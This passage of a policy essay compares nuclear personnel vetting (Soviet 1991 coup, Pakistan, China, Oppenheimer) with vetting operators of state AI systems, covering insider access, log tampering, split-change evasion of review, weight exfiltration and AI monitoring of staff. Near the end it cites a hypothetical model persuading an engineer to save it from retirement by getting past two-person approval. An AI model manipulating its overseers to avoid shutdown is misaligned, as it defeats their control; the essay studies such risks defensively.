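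Experts disagree about what the plotters could have done with the weapons. The defense minister, who had joined the coup, and the chief of the General Staff also had terminals. Sokov writes that both terminals gained full powers once the president's went silent, but Tsypkin says operators in Moscow switched them off. Sokov's best evidence is that nuclear forces, including Northern Fleet missile submarines, went on alert on August 19, but the General Staff might have ordered the alert through other channels. Both accounts suggest that the military could still have retaliated against an attack, but neither establishes that the plotters could have launched a first strike.

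During the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, the 12th Main Directorate held the nuclear warheads, and the views of its leaders remain unknown. Its staff near Khabarovsk loaded bombs onto aircraft when told to, so at least some of them followed the plotters' orders. The heads of the missile forces, air force and navy reportedly agreed to block any commands from the plotters to the strategic forces. But the air force chief, who openly opposed the coup, could not prevent the alert at Khabarovsk.

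Sokov concludes that the KGB chairman, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, acting together, were enough to take nuclear control from the president. The Los Angeles Times (1991) corrected its report that the chief of staff had supported the coup, because nobody had established that he did. Two determined men might therefore have been enough if the third did not object.

Tsypkin blames the General Staff's passivity during the coup on decades of fear of the secret police. The three officers at Foros also had a simpler reason to give way, because the KGB guards in the compound outnumbered them. The KGB's control of the gates and telephones mattered more that week than its files. The coup is therefore better evidence against giving one service many powers than against letting it vet people.

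The plotters also had a motive that McMahon and Slantchev's model leaves out. They thought Gorbachev was about to sign away the Soviet Union in a new treaty with its republics. They therefore saw him as part of the threat, and the seriousness of that threat gave them a reason to rebel.

Senator Sam Nunn questioned Gorbachev about nuclear control on September 2 and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021). That month, the government moved the leaders' bodyguards out of the KGB, and in December Boris Yeltsin created a separate agency for government communications. By 2004, Vladimir Putin had put the president's guards and telephones back under one organization, the Federal Protection Service. But a different agency, the FSB, inherited the KGB's job of watching the military, so no single chief now has all of Kryuchkov's powers.

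### A Pakistani agency beyond the courts

Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division (SPD) vets nuclear staff, and since 2010 it has also had legal power to investigate them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, that year's National Command Authority Act covers leaks and breaches of confidentiality by serving and retired staff, with prison terms of up to 25 years. A three-star army general heads the SPD, as NTI's *Strategic Plans Division (SPD)* notes, and the army took power in coups in 1958, 1977 and 1999.

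In January 2016 Pakistan's Supreme Court ruled that employees of the nuclear organizations could go to court over disputes about their service. *Workers' rights* (Malik, 2016) quotes Justice Ejaz Afzal asking what use rules were if the "whim of anybody at the higher pedestal" could replace them. The court saw no reason why enforceable employment rules would endanger secrets.

Parliament overrode the judgment within a year. Under the *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2016*, published in the Gazette of Pakistan, the employment rules have no statutory force unless the government approves and publishes them, regardless of any court ruling. Lawmakers backdated the change to 2010. According to the bill's official statement of purpose, quoted in Dawn's *Senate body passes NCA amendment bill*, the "doctrine of master and slave" (the usual legal phrase is "master and servant") governed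 relations between the authority and its employees. Officials told senators that lawsuits could expose classified documents, identify scientists and make foreign governments think Pakistan was losing control of its program.

A closed tribunal could have dealt with the reasonable worry about secrets. Senator Farhatullah Babar proposed one, modeled on the tribunal that hears other civil servants' cases, according to The Express Tribune's *In conflict with rights* (2016). His colleagues rejected it. Babar also objected that the law would cover more than 100,000 people, including thousands in agricultural and medical centers who had nothing to do with secret work.

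Pakistan further reduced the courts' power in November 2025, when it created a commander for a new National Strategic Command. Under the law published by the National Assembly of Pakistan, the prime minister can reappoint this officer on the army chief's recommendation, and no court may question the appointment. Abbasi reported in *Pakistan parliament approves bill reshaping military command structure* that the National Assembly later approved adding both officers to the National Command Authority.

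There is no public case of the SPD using its vetting to punish a rival or promote a protégé. This is weak reassurance, because an employee with such a complaint would struggle to get a court to hear it and might fear prosecution for telling a journalist.

### China's inspectors

In China, the power to judge officers has moved from the political departments to the discipline inspectors. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center, counts more than 100 senior officers removed, expelled or suspected missing since 2022, of whom the military has announced only 38. For most of the others, no charge has been published that they or their colleagues could dispute.

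The inspectors investigated Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli while the inspectors' chief, Zhang Shengmin, sat on the Central Military Commission with both men. According to Xinhua, they found that the two had formed cliques and taken bribes for promotions. When the case was over, Zhang Shengmin was the only active officer left on the commission. This does not show that he started the investigation to advance his career, since the party leadership approved it and Xi Jinping had his own reasons to want Zhang Youxia removed.

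The inspectors also do not appear to command troops or guard the leader, the powers that made Beria and Kryuchkov dangerous. The more immediate danger is that they protect their friends. Wuthnow warns that the inspection system could become a vested interest. In July 2026 Xi put Zhang Shuguang in charge of investigating military corruption, according to the Associated Press's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026). Zhang came from the army's political work system, The Strategist reports, so he may have to investigate people he has worked with for years.

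Zhang Shengmin has called for closer cooperation with civilian anti-corruption authorities, including shared information and joint disciplinary measures, according to China Daily's *Senior official calls for tougher oversight to root out corruption* (2026). This cooperation could help inspectors catch contractors who bribe officers, but it would be a check on the inspectors only if civilians could investigate them too.

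### Checks on the vetters

States have several ways to limit what a vetter can do, and a determined vetter has a way around each of them:

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | How a vetter might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Removal on secret or invented grounds | Give a vague reason, such as lost confidence |
| Review by another official | Settling a personal grudge | Choose or intimidate the reviewer |
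| Hearing before a judge | Use of false evidence | Withhold the evidence as classified |
| Outside inspection | Favoritism across many cases | Deny the inspectors clearances |
| Separate powers to remove and appoint | Filling posts with clients | Keep rejecting everyone else |
| Rotation of vetters | Long-lasting networks | Leave loyal deputies in charge of the files |

When the American military program decertifies someone, it gives them written reasons and has a second official review the decision. The Energy Department adds a hearing. A hearing doesn't guarantee a fair result, as the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer found when he lost his clearance after one in 1954, but it leaves a record that others can examine later.

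Inspectors who can see many cases could detect abuses that no single hearing would reveal. One rejected candidate cannot prove favoritism, but an inspector might notice that a vetter rejects 60% of candidates while colleagues reject 10%. The inspectors would need to get their own clearances from someone other than the vetter they are inspecting.

Rotating commanders has a drawback, because a commander who has known a crew for years is more likely to notice that someone has changed. It makes more sense to rotate the investigators and file-keepers, whose work depends less on knowing people personally.

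These checks still allow a vetter to suspend someone immediately, as long as other people decide whether the suspension becomes permanent and who takes over the post.

### What American courts leave to the president

The American safeguards have a gap because anyone who loses a security clearance must also leave the PRP. An official who can revoke clearances can therefore remove a missile officer without convincing the officer's commander that anything is wrong, and the reviewing official would have little left to decide.

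Courts rarely second-guess such decisions. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a facility in Washington State that serviced Trident missile submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance, mainly because of his criminal record, and then dismissed him. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the denial. The board could check only things like whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed required procedures. The Court reasoned that predicting whether someone will betray secrets is a judgment for the executive branch, which has the expertise and bears the responsibility.

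That reasoning is persuasive when an agency is honestly making such a prediction, but much weaker when an official uses a clearance decision to punish someone. A court that declines to examine the reasons for the decision cannot easily tell which is happening.

A 1995 executive order entitles most people who lose a clearance to a written explanation, a chance to reply, and an appeal to a panel of at least three members, two of them from outside the security field. But agency heads can bypass these steps in some cases, and a president can change the order.

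President Donald Trump has openly revoked the security clearances of critics and opponents. On January 20, 2025, he ordered the clearances of about 50 former officials revoked. Nearly all had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that Russia might be behind the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop. In March he withdrew access to classified information from 15 named people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. That August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials.

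The administration said that the letter's signers had misused the prestige of their old jobs to influence an election, and that Gabbard's targets had politicized or leaked intelligence. Former officials have no right to see secrets, and Biden had stopped Trump's intelligence briefings in 2021, citing Trump's erratic behavior. But announcing revocations in lists makes it hard to believe that anyone weighed each person's trustworthiness, the judgment that *Egan* protects.

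Some lower courts have started to draw that distinction. In May and June 2025, four federal judges struck down orders against law firms, which included steps to suspend the clearances of the firms' employees, and the government appealed. In December another judge blocked the revocation of Zaid's clearance because the government had skipped the usual individual assessment.

The best-known targets were politicians, lawyers and former officials. A missile officer would have more to lose, because the job depends on the clearance, and would find it harder to pay for a lawsuit. The Supreme Court said in *Egan* that Congress could provide for more review. Congress has done so narrowly, by forbidding agencies to revoke clearances in retaliation for lawful whistleblowing. An officer who lost a clearance for another improper reason would still depend mainly on the executive branch to correct its own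 mistake.

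## What changes when only a handful of people can do the job?

A commander who can expect a replacement can act on a slight doubt about a crew member. A missile officer who wrongly loses a clearance may never get the job back, but the squadron can usually carry on because the Air Force can train someone else. American commanders removed thousands of people from nuclear duty in a typical year between 1975 and 1990, and the forces kept working. After the Malmstrom scandal, the Air Force still had the launch officers who were not implicated and crews at two other bases who operated the same missile.

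### Thirty people for twenty posts

Suppose a state has 30 people able to run a critical system and 20 posts to fill. If screening rules out 15% of them, about 25 remain, enough to fill every post with a few to spare. If it rules out 40%, 18 remain, and officials must either leave two posts empty or accept two people who failed the screening.

Chance also matters more in small pools. If each of the 30 people has a 30% chance of failing, 21 will pass on average, but there is about a 27% chance that fewer than 20 will. With 3,000 candidates for 2,000 posts, the same screen would almost never leave a shortage.

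Some candidates also rule themselves out. If a fifth of the 30 refuse the monitoring that comes with the job, even the 15% screen leaves only about 20.

Shortages can lead commanders to bend standards even in large forces, as when the Air Force major kept three men with psychiatric problems at work. A shortage of guards may also have made the Air Force more lenient when it reconsidered old exclusions in 2016. The services do not appear to publish how often they waive standards because of shortages, so it is hard to tell how common this is.

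Bending a standard can be justified, because leaving a post empty is dangerous too. If 18 people do the work of 20, each does 11% more, and long hours cause some of the fatigue and stress that vetting is meant to detect. An official should compare the risk from the least suitable recruit with the risk from overworking everyone else. That comparison is legitimate as long as the official records it honestly and doesn't persuade themselves that the recruit met the standard.

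### What a small crew can learn from its own record

A small crew's clean record is weak evidence that its members are reliable. Suppose a crew of 20 works for five years, or 100 person-years, without anyone proving unreliable. If each person had a 3% chance of proving unreliable each year, the crew would still have about a 5% chance of such a record (0.97¹⁰⁰). By the usual statistical convention, the record is therefore consistent with any yearly rate up to about 3%. The American program removed 2.9% of its people in 1990, so this crew could be about as unreliable as the American nuclear forces were that year.

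The same clean record in a force of 1,000 could rule out any rate above about 0.06%. The crew of 20 would have to go 150 years without a failure to rule out a yearly rate above 0.1%.

The crew could not easily tell whether a change to its vetting had worked, either. Suppose better vetting halves the yearly failure rate per person from 2% to 1%. Over five years, a crew of 20 would expect one failure with the new vetting and two with the old. By chance, a crew with the new vetting would still have at least as many failures as one with the old about 39% of the time. These figures assume that someone notices every failure.

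Small crews can learn more by counting minor events, such as skipped checks and late reports, which happen often enough to show a trend. They can also run exercises in which a supervisor plants an error to see who reports it. These exercises measure alertness and willingness to speak up fairly well, but they are a poor test of who would take a bribe.

### Friends, rivals and the official in charge

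In a large force, a commander can often find someone who knows an officer's work but isn't a close friend or competing for the same promotion. In a crew of 20, most colleagues will be close friends or rivals after a few years, with reason to keep quiet about an officer's problems or to exaggerate them. To correct for these biases, a commander needs some evidence from a person who has neither.

Small crews also make it harder to report a colleague anonymously. An officer reported for drinking can't easily tell who made the report if 60 people might have noticed, but if only three colleagues worked with the officer that week, each is an obvious suspect. A commander could protect the source by withholding details from the officer, but that would make a false accusation harder to answer.

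The certifying official may also depend on the person under review. If removing the best engineer would halt the project, doing so could hurt the official's own career. When Beria received complaints about the physicist Altshuler, he asked whether the bomb project needed him. The official may not be able to judge the engineer's explanations either. If the engineer is the only person who fully understands the system and says that a strange login was routine maintenance, there may be nobody else to ask.

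### Oppenheimer's clearance

American officials faced the same question about J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bombs. They cleared him in 1943 and revoked his clearance in 1954, largely on the same facts about his past.

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb program. In a memoir passage reprinted in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind* (2025), he recalls that nobody he consulted was enthusiastic about making Oppenheimer director of the bomb laboratory. Oppenheimer had hardly ever managed anything and had no Nobel Prize. Ernest Lawrence was the only person Groves felt sure could do the job, but Lawrence was running another part of the project, which would have collapsed without him.

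Oppenheimer had given money to left-wing causes, sometimes through communists, and his brother, wife and former fiancée had all been communists. The project's security officers reported that they "could not and would not clear him," as Groves recalled in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Groves read the original evidence himself and decided that Oppenheimer's value outweighed the risk. On July 20, 1943, he ordered a clearance "irrespective of the information which you have," calling Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project." By then Oppenheimer had been leading the physics of the bomb for about a year.

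A more serious problem emerged the next month, when Oppenheimer told a security officer about an attempt to obtain information for the Soviet Union. He had refused to help, but he invented part of the story and withheld the name of his friend Haakon Chevalier to protect him. In early September he told Groves that he would name the friend if ordered to. Smyth (1954) reports in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that Groves waited until December to give the order. Groves may have had other reasons for the delay, but he would probably have been less patient with someone he could replace.

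After the war, Oppenheimer became the chief scientific adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the weapons program. *In the matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Phippen, 2023) describes how Oppenheimer opposed building a hydrogen bomb and publicly humiliated Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953. That November a former congressional aide sent the FBI a letter accusing Oppenheimer of disloyalty, and in December the commission suspended his clearance.

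In April and May 1954, a three-member board heard about 40 witnesses on whether to restore Oppenheimer's clearance. It concluded that he was loyal and unusually discreet, but voted two to one against restoring it. The process was unfair because his lawyer could not see classified evidence and the FBI illegally listened to their telephone calls. On June 28, two days before his consulting contract was due to end, the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one against him. One of the four discussed a suggestion to let the contract lapse instead, in an opinion published with the decision (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954).

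Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under the law as it stood in 1954, because he thought it left no room to consider even "imperative usefulness." But officials did consider Oppenheimer's usefulness. Kenneth Nichols, the commission's general manager, wrote that he had been essential during the war but was now "far from being indispensable." Other scientists had become more skilled, and the commission had used his services on only six days in two years. Campbell (1954), one of the four commissioners who voted against clearance, called this finding "compelling" in a separate opinion in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. Oppenheimer's replaceability evidently counted against him, even though his usefulness could not have counted in his favor if Groves was right about the law.

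Smyth, the only commissioner to vote for Oppenheimer, was more consistent. He wanted to weigh what Oppenheimer could contribute against the danger that he would reveal secrets, and he thought that danger was small. Investigators had followed Oppenheimer, opened his mail and checked his calls for much of 11 years without finding that he had ever given away a secret.

Scarcity partly explains the reversal, but Strauss's grudge, the argument over the hydrogen bomb and the anticommunist mood of the time also mattered. Scarcity also explains why Groves overruled his security officers in 1943. His decision worked out, but one good result is weak evidence for the method, and a real Soviet spy, Klaus Fuchs, got into the same laboratory.

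The way officials removed Oppenheimer also risked making experts scarcer. Phippen reports that 494 scientists at Los Alamos signed a petition warning that the decision would make it harder for defense laboratories to recruit talent. The Energy Department vacated the decision in December 2022 because the process was flawed.

### The pool of AI experts

There seems to be no reliable public count of the people who can build or run the most advanced AI systems. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the legal research institute LawAI reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and similar companies employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security. The US government has some experts, but their teams are small and overextended. Probably far fewer people could take over a particular system at short notice, because even an excellent engineer from another company would need time to learn how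 it works.

Many of these experts were born abroad. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) reports that, by one measure, nearly half of the world's top-tier AI researchers come from China. The measure uses where people earned their undergraduate degrees and includes researchers who never left China, so the share in American companies is probably lower. Some of those who moved have also become US citizens, who can hold clearances. Still, if 12 of the 30 people in the earlier example were not citizens, a citizenship rule would leave 18 before anyone assessed their character.

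Citizens may wait months for a clearance. ClearanceJobs reports that a first Top Secret clearance for a defense contractor's employee now takes 243 days on average, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. In September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

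The official figure is lower, but it covers only the fastest 90% of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts investigations for high-risk jobs, including those that need a Top Secret clearance, at 60 days, down from 157. If this figure and the 97-day average for all cases covered the same people, the slowest tenth of investigations would take about 430 days ((97 − 0.9 × 60) ÷ 0.1). This is a rough guess because the two figures cover different groups, but AI specialists with relatives abroad could well be among the slow cases. GAO also found that 86% of the clearance timing data it analyzed were inaccurate.

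Agencies often avoid the wait by letting people start early. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting can begin work after a preliminary check, although only about half of agencies supplied data. This is a reasonable risk for most jobs, but it is much harder to justify for someone who could copy an entire AI system on the first day.

LawAI examined three ways for the government to bring in outside experts during an emergency:

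| Hiring route | Main limitation |
|---|---|
| Temporary assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Cannot be used for staff of for-profit companies |
| Appointment as an expert or consultant | The expert may not do work that regular employees already do |
| "Schedule A" appointment | No arrangement for sharing costs with the expert's employer |

Even these faster routes routinely take three to six months. Experts from AI companies may also own stock options that create a conflict of interest, and few would want to sell them for a short government job. A permanent operator would have more reason to sell, but would have to accept government pay for longer.

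Strict living conditions could shrink the pool further. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would work at a startup instead. Physicists at Los Alamos accepted isolation, but they had fewer well-paid alternatives and the country was at war.

### When people leave on principle

Resignations can change a small group as much as vetting does. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Key colleagues who remained at the company publicly endorsed that view, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). The following month, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged others to leave too in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), though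 he acknowledged that people who stay have more information and resources to improve things.

Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that many AI safety researchers expect "less conscientious people" to take their place if they leave.

Suppose 5 of 20 operators would refuse to take part in something they thought was dangerous, and managers pair all 20 at random. About 45% of pairs would include at least one of the five. If three of them resign and their replacements would go along with anything, the figure falls to 19%. In a force of 10,000 with the same share of such operators, three resignations would make almost no difference.

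But people who stay and never object provide no protection, and people who leave can do useful work elsewhere. Benton, for example, was about to join METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. Scarcity also gives people who might object some leverage, because a company or government that would struggle to replace them has a reason to listen before they go. Whether someone's departure makes a system safer depends on who replaces them and whether anyone outside can act on what they know.

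### Making people easier to replace

Training a reserve is the most direct remedy. If screening rejects 40% of candidates, a state would need about 34 qualified people to expect to fill 20 posts (20 ÷ 0.6). LawAI proposes a national reserve corps of AI experts who would get their clearances in advance and train together. Officials could then vet people before an emergency made any of them seem essential. But every reservist learns how the system works, and some will lose their skills between exercises. Reservists would not need live access until called up.

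Sharing staff among several agencies or laboratories would make better use of existing experts. Visiting staff could also assess people who are neither their friends nor their rivals. Five crews of 20 that pooled their records would have 500 person-years of data after five years, and a clean record would rule out yearly failure rates above about 0.6%. However, one disloyal person who moved among five systems could damage all of them.

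Simplifying a job is a less expensive way to enlarge the pool of people who can do it. Missile crews work from checklists, which helps the Air Force turn new lieutenants into launch officers. Tasks such as checking that a change has the required approvals, or stopping a system in an emergency, might also be reduced to checklists. But a partner who knows only the checklist may not notice when an expert does something subtly wrong, so simplification would weaken the two-person rule for complicated work.

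The best first step is to reduce the powers of each post, because that limits the harm if anyone is misjudged. An AI model's weights are the files that someone would have to copy to steal it. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting them, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories does not require direct access to the full weights of the most advanced models. The strictest rules would apply only to small groups. Withdrawing access that people don't need requires no extra staff, but giving each power to a different person could require many more.

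This would not have helped Groves in 1943, because the director of Los Alamos had to know almost everything. Any program will probably have a few posts like that. If the only plausible candidate for one of them fails the vetting, someone who does not need the project to succeed should decide whether to make an exception.

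## What carries over to the people who would operate state AI systems?

Suppose a tax agency uses an AI system to choose which companies to audit, and 30 people keep it running. One of those people could edit a few lines of the system's instructions to make it less likely to choose companies that had donated to the president's campaign. This might take only ten minutes alone at a keyboard, and colleagues might mistake the change for one of the dozens of routine edits they see each week. A missile officer who wanted to misuse a weapon would have a harder time, because he would need codes and accomplices.

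Nuclear vetting starts with grading the posts, and the agency could start the same way.

### The posts that matter

The people who could misuse a state AI system hold at least seven kinds of power:

| Person who can | Harm that person could do | Rough nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model's training | Build in a bias or a hidden loyalty | Warhead designer |
| Write its standing instructions | Redirect it within minutes | Person who prepares targeting material |
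| Copy its weights | Give the whole system to someone else | Warhead custodian |
| Grant access | Let in an accomplice or lock out an objector | Guard who controls entry |
| Alter the logs | Hide what anyone else did | Keeper of the entry log at a warhead store |
| Approve deployment | Release a version that failed its tests | Officer who signs for a warhead's release |
| Shut it down | Halt a vital service, or let a dangerous system run | Crew that can inhibit another crew's launch |

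All seven posts would meet the Pentagon's test for a critical post if the holder understood the system.

Most other checks depend on the logs, but the person who can alter them could easily be overlooked because changing a record harms nobody directly. Someone who could both rewrite the instructions and edit the logs could act alone without leaving a trace. Seven powers make 21 possible pairs, and an agency could review each pair and decide which ones no single person may hold.

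Ordinary users don't need this kind of vetting. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the US military's AI service, has more than 1.3 million users. A user can misuse the answers they get, but an operator can change them for everyone. The distinction between users and operators will blur as users build AI agents that act for them, which GenAI.mil already allows.

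It is harder to decide whether the program should cover people who help train a model. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, point out that many companies leave fine-tuning to poorly paid gig workers whose values are largely unknown. The Pentagon's rule for the plumber working beside a warhead suggests that these workers could stay outside the program if certified staff check what they produce and would recognize tampering.

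### What companies and governments require now

The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers companies that provide the riskiest general-purpose AI models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, signatories must run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or alter an unreleased model's weights, or who might reasonably gain that access. Signatories must also train staff to recognize and report insider threats. The code does not cover systems that others build with these models, so it would not apply to the tax agency's own engineers.

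California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, including those from the developers' own use of their models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither law sets a minimum standard for these plans. A company has to follow its plan, but the plan could include very little about vetting.

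AI companies' internal practices are hard to see from outside. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a composite of a leading AI company, based on published documents and employees' talks. Several people there must approve access to the most sensitive assets, the network limits how fast data can leave, and a central system monitors for unusual activity. These controls resemble a missile base's locks and two-person rules more than its interviews and medical checks.

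In February 2026 Anthropic said that stopping sophisticated insiders would take security investments beyond what it had achieved, Delaney and colleagues report. Its new safety policy, published that month, recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The American nuclear manual is less strict about senior people, since some reviewing officials need no certification. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the company's new risk reports but cautions that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

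Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators how many people hold each kind of access, who has broken security rules, and how many employees the companies have flagged as possible risks. They would keep these reports confidential because details of the defenses could help a malicious insider. That is a good reason to withhold the details, but a weaker reason to withhold totals like those Abrams published for removals from nuclear duty.

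Government staff who run AI on classified networks face the usual rules for people with clearances. Pistillo and colleagues list common standards for judging applicants, continuous vetting, and monitoring of what users do on every classified network. According to AI Frontiers, the National Security Agency began requiring two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden's leaks.

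However, clearances depend on access to secrets, and an AI system can be very powerful without containing any. The tax agency's engineers might need only an ordinary background investigation, even though they could affect thousands of companies. A clearance also wouldn't address exhaustion or illness.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) proposes adapting government background checks for AI companies. Commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past jobs, while clearance investigators also look at finances, foreign contacts, drug use and mental health treatment. The paper cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Several of its authors work for firms that sell AI security services and could gain if companies spend more on security.

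The experts consulted for the paper ranked better background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of the ten most important measures. That seems about right, since background checks mostly work when people first join. The paper's more useful suggestion is to vet people again whenever their access changes significantly. An engineer's permissions can grow for years without a change of job title, so a review tied to promotions would miss it.

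### Where the comparison breaks down

The two-person rule works well for warheads partly because critical acts are rare enough to get both people's full attention. Software crews make changes all day. If the tax agency's crew made 40 changes each working day, or about 10,000 a year, a second engineer would need about 1,670 hours to check each one for ten minutes. That is nearly a full working year. Under that load, reviewers would start to skim, much as the airmen at Minot skipped their checks of the missiles.

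An insider could also split one harmful change into several that look harmless. If five small edits each have a 90% chance of passing review, all five will pass 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The agency could sort changes by what they affect, though it would then have to watch whoever does the sorting. Edits to the system's goals, access rules or logs would get a slow review by two people, and the rest would get a quick one.

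One large advantage of software is that the agency can usually restore an earlier version and redo the audits, whereas nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. This advantage shrinks if the AI system makes arrests or chooses military targets, because some of its effects would be permanent.

Theft is a worse problem with AI than with nuclear weapons because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. An honest count will reveal a missing warhead, but no inventory can show how many copies of a model exist. According to AI Frontiers, the files can run to terabytes but are trivial to copy for someone with unrestricted access. Limits on outgoing data help a great deal. At 10 gigabytes a day, it would take 200 days to move a 2-terabyte model out of the building. A stolen copy also loses value as better models appear, although it could do plenty of harm in the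 meantime.

The operator may also have more discretion than any missile officer. A launch crew cannot choose its targets. At the tax agency, someone has to tell the system whether to look for the most revenue or the most serious fraud, and that choice affects every audit. An honest and competent engineer could choose badly, or make a political decision without realizing it. The agency could borrow the Soviet depots' rule about written orders and require every change of goal to cite the official decision it carries out.

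The case for unquestioning obedience rests on deterrence, so it is also much weaker here. Almost any change to a tax system can wait for a lawyer to read it. An agency would therefore have little reason to remove someone like Major Hering for asking how to recognize an unlawful order.

An AI system might also influence the people who guard it, which a warhead cannot do. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a hypothetical security engineer who has grown attached to a model and wants to save it from retirement. His company requires two people to approve a transfer of the weights, so he invents a plausible business reason. The Pentagon's list of warning signs does not cover this kind of compromised insider.

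### What transfers, stage by stage

**Fewest posts.** This stage transfers best. An agency can grant a permission for one hour and let it expire, which is far more precise than a key to a warhead store can be. But a smaller crew has fewer people who might notice or refuse a bad order. The agency can avoid much of this problem by letting many more people see changes to the system than can make them. Perhaps five of the 30 could change its goals, while all 30 and an outside auditor would learn of every change within minutes. Some of the people with this access might leak how the system picks its targets, but for most government work that is probably the smaller risk.

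**Screening.** Debt, blackmail and dishonesty can compromise an engineer as easily as a missile officer, so screening should still ask about them. But entry screening only weakly predicted later reliability in the American program, so officials should not expect too much from it. Martin and Mercer likewise report that most known insiders turned harmful after joining. Some of the medical standards could be looser, because an engineer on a sedating medicine can usually postpone a risky change. Few people can run the most advanced systems, so an agency should drop any standard it cannot connect to a particular harm.

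**Continuing evaluation.** Computer logs can show an engineer's actions in more detail than any squadron commander ever had, but they show much less about the engineer's condition. Supervisors at civilian nuclear plants can notice drinking and drug use because they work beside people. A manager who knows a colleague only through messages and code would miss most of the signs. People in critical posts should probably spend at least part of each week in the same building as someone responsible for monitoring their condition.

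Friends on a software team will be as reluctant to report one another as friends were at Malmstrom, where silence became the custom. But members of a software team already check one another's work, which can make reporting easier. An engineer who writes "I don't understand why this edit is needed" questions the change without accusing anyone, and the question is already on record if the answer is unconvincing. This helps with sabotage and carelessness, but not with a colleague who is drinking or depressed.

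The agency can cancel an engineer's access in seconds, but it can't be sure that this ends the danger, because the engineer may have kept a copy of the weights or left a hidden way back in. It should therefore search an engineer's recent changes when it suspends them over a suspected betrayal, but not when it suspends them for grief or illness, because people would stop admitting to either. The Energy Department's protection of pay during removal would also be worth copying, because it would make people more willing to admit to these problems.

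An AI agency should offer anyone who loses a post a hearing before a judge, as the Energy Department does. That person may have objected to an improper order, and an appeal through the chain of command would go back to the people who gave the order. The judge would need technical help to tell a sensible objection from obstruction, and there are few independent experts.

### AI that watches the staff

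No supervisor could review everything 30 engineers do in a day, so agencies will be tempted to have AI review it. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic's safety roadmap includes keeping comprehensive records of critical development work and using AI to search them for insider threats.

Baweja, Barr and Murphy, researchers at a US Energy Department laboratory, see some promise in the idea for nuclear sites (*Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, 2025). Software does not get tired, and it can connect signs that no single person would see together, such as an odd visit to a restricted room followed by an unusual login. It might also detect fatigue from someone's face or eye movements, so that people would not have to report their friends.

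False alarms are a serious problem. The report cites a study in which software identified suspicious activity at a simulated reactor with 99% accuracy, but warns that even highly accurate software can fail when the event is very rare. Suppose the tax agency's software checks each of its 30 operators every working day, wrongly flags 1% of honest days, and catches 99% of harmful acts. It would raise about 75 false alarms a year (30 × 250 × 0.01). If there were one harmful act in ten years, investigators would have to look through about 750 false alarms to find it.

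Baweja and colleagues conclude that nobody should use AI to predict insider threats, and that it should only inform the people who judge a case. They also think software that scores a person's overall trustworthiness may never perform well enough to use, because there are so few known insiders to test it on. Narrower uses look more sensible. Fatigue is common, so an alarm about it is more likely to be right. An attempt to move a terabyte of data at midnight is rare, but investigators can quickly check whether it happened and who approved it.

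An official who controlled the system could also misuse its alarms. At the same 1% rate, an honest operator would have a 92% chance of setting off at least one in a year (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). The official could therefore find an alarm against almost anyone without fabricating one, then pursue those against critics and ignore those against friends. A critic could not easily show that this was unfair without seeing everyone else's alarms.

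Baweja and colleagues warn that monitoring could enable harassment or retribution, and they recommend independent oversight of whom the system is used to watch. The overseers would need to see the alarms that officials dropped as well as the ones they pursued. The program should also cover the staff who maintain the monitoring software, since they could stop it from raising alarms.

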